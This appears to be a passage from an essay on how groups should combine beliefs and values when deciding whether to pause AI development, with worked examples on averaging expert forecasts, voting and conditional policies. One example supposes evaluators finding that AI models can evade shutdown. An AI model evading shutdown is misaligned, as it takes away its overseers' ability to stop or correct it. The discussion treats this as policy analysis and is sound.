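The utilities people give an outcome often depend partly on their beliefs about what will follow from it. As Mongin points out, a hole in the ozone layer is bad because of certain scientific facts. "State control of AI" is a similar case. Suppose Petra and Rafael both give a well-run AI industry a utility of +2 and an abusive one −6, whoever controls it.

| | Chance AI is well run if the state controls it | Chance AI is well run if it does not | Overall chance AI is well run after a pause |
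|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 87.5% | 12.5% | 80% |
| Rafael | 12.5% | 87.5% | 80% |

These beliefs produce the utilities of +1 and −5 in the first table. Petra and Rafael turn out to have the same values, and both think a pause has an 80% chance of ending well. Averaging their overall forecasts gives 80% and an expected utility of +0.4, so the group now pauses. The group's decision changed only because the analyst described the outcomes differently.

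Gilboa and colleagues' condition now requires the group to respect their unanimity, because they agree on the probabilities that matter. But they reached 80% for opposite reasons. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects to the condition for a related reason: people may agree about a probability only because each has different private information. Before relying on a shared figure, a group should find out what each person based it on.

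### Panels that pool expert probabilities

An official who consults experts can make the same mistake by averaging each step of their forecasts separately. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and thinks a pause would cut it by a quarter. Another puts it at 20% and thinks a pause would not reduce it at all. If a pause would reduce the value of a good outcome by 1%, both should advise against it. An official who averages the two risks, and then averages the two reductions, gets a risk of about 10% that a pause would cut by an eighth, so she pauses. If she instead averages the experts' risks with a pause, and then their risks without one, she gets 10.045% with a pause and 10.06% without, so she proceeds. When everyone has the same utilities, averaging complete forecasts can't overturn unanimous advice, because the group's expected utility is then the average of its members'.

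Even when experts all give the same probability, it may be the wrong one for the group to adopt. Dietrich asks whether a group should say exactly 70% if every expert does. Suppose two experts both started at 2% for some danger, and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate to 5%. Their average is 5%, but the two pieces of evidence together justify about 12% if they are independent. Someone with Greg's break-even probability of 7.5% would proceed at 5% and pause at 12%. If both experts had read the same report, 5% would be right. Dietrich therefore recommends that experts report their initial probabilities as well as their final ones.

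Mongin gives a more extreme example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of black balls and a very few white ones, look at it in secret, and put it back. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say the number is probably odd, since the other ball is probably black. If both people say this, the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is even. The problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own. Averages are therefore safer after experts have shared their evidence, as participants did in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study.

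The kind of average matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose Petra and Rafael learn something that is four times as likely if a pause would lead to state control than if it would not. Updating their average credence of 50% gives 80%, but updating their separate credences and then averaging gives 64%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 80% whether they average or update first. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group which maximises expected utility and updates consistently has to average values in the ordinary way and beliefs geometrically, given continuity and a minimal respect for unanimity. Averaging beliefs geometrically would still not justify Petra and Rafael's pause in the first table, where no credence makes the average utility positive.

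*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses experts who agree on what an option is worth but hold very different beliefs. A decision maker might reasonably take those differences as a sign that none of the experts is reliable and choose a safer option.

### Three ways for a group to decide

Pooling facts and values separately, as Hammond and Adelman did in Denver, makes it easy to see what a decision depends on and to correct a mistaken forecast. However, the group may then reject an option that every member prefers. It also needs a common scale for utilities, and members have a reason to exaggerate theirs. If Rafael reported −50 instead of −5, the average would move much further towards his view.

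Voting on the options needs no probabilities or utilities, and a unanimous group gets what it wants. But a vote doesn't show why people chose an option or how much they care. The result can also conflict with what most members believe. Suppose three legislators will vote for a pause only if they think AI is dangerous and a pause would help. The first believes both claims, the second believes only that AI is dangerous, and the third believes only that a pause would help. Two of the three accept each claim, but the pause loses two to one.

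Bargaining over a *conditional policy*, which takes effect only if a stated event occurs, can satisfy people whose beliefs differ. Suppose Sonia and Tomas agree that a pause would be worth +10 if evaluators find within a year that AI models can evade shutdown, and −2 otherwise, but disagree about how likely that finding is. The table compares two policies against never pausing, which is worth 0.

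| | Credence in the finding | Pause now | Pause only after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia | 60% | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Tomas | 5% | −1.4 | +0.5 |

Sonia and Tomas both prefer the conditional pause, and they can agree on it without settling who is right about the models. However, if waiting for the finding would waste more than about 13% of the benefit of a pause, Sonia would rather pause now. She might still accept the conditional policy, because Tomas won't agree to anything stronger.

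They would also have to define the finding precisely and trust each other to act on it. A developer that would have to stop after a bad test result has a reason to avoid tests that might produce one. It may also change its policy before the condition is met, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

A conditional policy can also be spuriously unanimous if each side accepts it only because it expects to win. The parties can check this with a belief swap, in which each considers the policy using the other's credence. Sonia and Tomas would both still prefer the conditional pause after the swap. Petra and Rafael's original pause fails this test because each would oppose it with the other's credence. Ending their pause as soon as the state took control would not solve the problem, because the pause would then be worth +0.9 to Rafael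 but −0.5 to Petra, and she would refuse.
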